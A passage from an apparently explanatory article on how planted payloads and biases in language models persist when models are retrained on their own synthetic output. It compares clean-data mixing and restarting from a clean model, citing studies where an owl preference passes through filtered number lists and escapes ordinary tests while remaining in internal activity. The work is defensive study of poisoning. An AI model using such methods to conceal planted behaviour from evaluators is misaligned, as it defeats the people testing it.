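Whether this counts as failure depends on what the developer wants. A company that uses the choices to learn what its customers like has lost that information, but if the aim is to keep a planted advert rare, returning to the proportions in clean data is a good result. In the Quillfeather example, filling half of each training set with clean text would reduce the multiplier from 1.76 to 0.88, and the recommendations would gradually disappear.

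### How much clean data helps

Other studies of repeated training suggest that clean data slows the damage but does not fully prevent it. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) found this for language models trained from scratch on earlier models' output. In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025), a 6.9-billion-parameter model went through three generations of training with 30% synthetic and 70% outside data. Its accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 24.1% to 23.8%, then 21.3%, then 18.9%.

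The paper suggests that the outside data keeps performance from falling below some floor. The results don't yet show one, because performance fell 2.4 points in the last generation, almost as much as in the one before. Neither study involved a planted payload, and synthetic text can introduce new errors in every generation. A payload that an attacker planted once is not added again, so the same proportion of clean data might control it better than it controls those errors.

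### Restarting from a clean model

Restarting each generation from the original model prevents weight changes from accumulating, which is why it stopped most of the growth under preference training. It does not clean the synthetic data, so a new model trained on infected samples can still learn the payload from them, as its predecessor did. The original model also has to be clean, because a backdoor in it would return with every restart.

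In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) compared continued and restarted training over five generations. They started with 27,752 short biographies of people in 28 professions and had a small Qwen model write new ones, giving it either the first 30 tokens of a real biography or three complete biographies as examples. They then measured how much the model's performance at identifying professions differed between men and women.

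| Seeds for new biographies | Gap before synthetic training | Continued: highest | Continued: final | Restarted: highest | Restarted: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 30 tokens | 13.2 | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Three examples | 13.2 | 18.8 | 13.5 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that restarting weakens the growth of bias but does not stop it. Their results support this for the 30-token seeds, but with three examples, the restarted models ended up more biased than the continued ones. The continued model's score on a general-knowledge test had also dropped to 24.6%, about what guessing would achieve, while the restarted model still scored 37.3%. The continued model's smaller bias gap may therefore partly reflect a loss of ability.

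In the 30-token version with restarts, the gap rose to 17.5 in the first generation and then fluctuated without a clear upward trend. That fits with restarting limiting a change to roughly one step. But gender bias is a difficult test for this defence, because the original model already had it. A planted payload would be missing from a clean starting model, so each generation would have to learn it from the data alone.

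In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to name the owl when asked to choose an animal, then had it continue 30,000 lists of numbers. They filtered out every output that contained words, trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest, and repeated the process for ten generations.

The first model named owls in every test answer. The next one, averaged over three separate chains, did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. The decline slowed; each generation kept an average of 86% of the previous rate at first and 93% later. A constant 86% would have left 14% by the tenth generation, so extrapolating from a few early measurements would have underestimated how long the preference lasted.

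These chains were favourable cases, partly because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three for the high rate at which the first model's output passed the filter. Across eight first models that differed only in their random choices, the share of output that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In an additional chain, the first model wrote mostly text, the filter removed nearly all of it, and the preference did not reach the next generation. The researchers also trained all the models by adjusting only a small set of added weights. They cite other work in which this kind of hidden transfer disappeared when training could change the whole model.

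Even so, restarting ten times from a model without the preference did not remove it, and an ordinary test could have missed it. Vo and colleagues tested the tenth-generation models without the default system prompt (the standing instructions used in training), and none of their 180 answers named owls. The models' internal activity still showed a shift similar to the first models'. Adding the tenth-generation shift to the original model made it name owls in 19% of answers, even without the system prompt. Developers should therefore test a restarted model both with and without the training system prompt.
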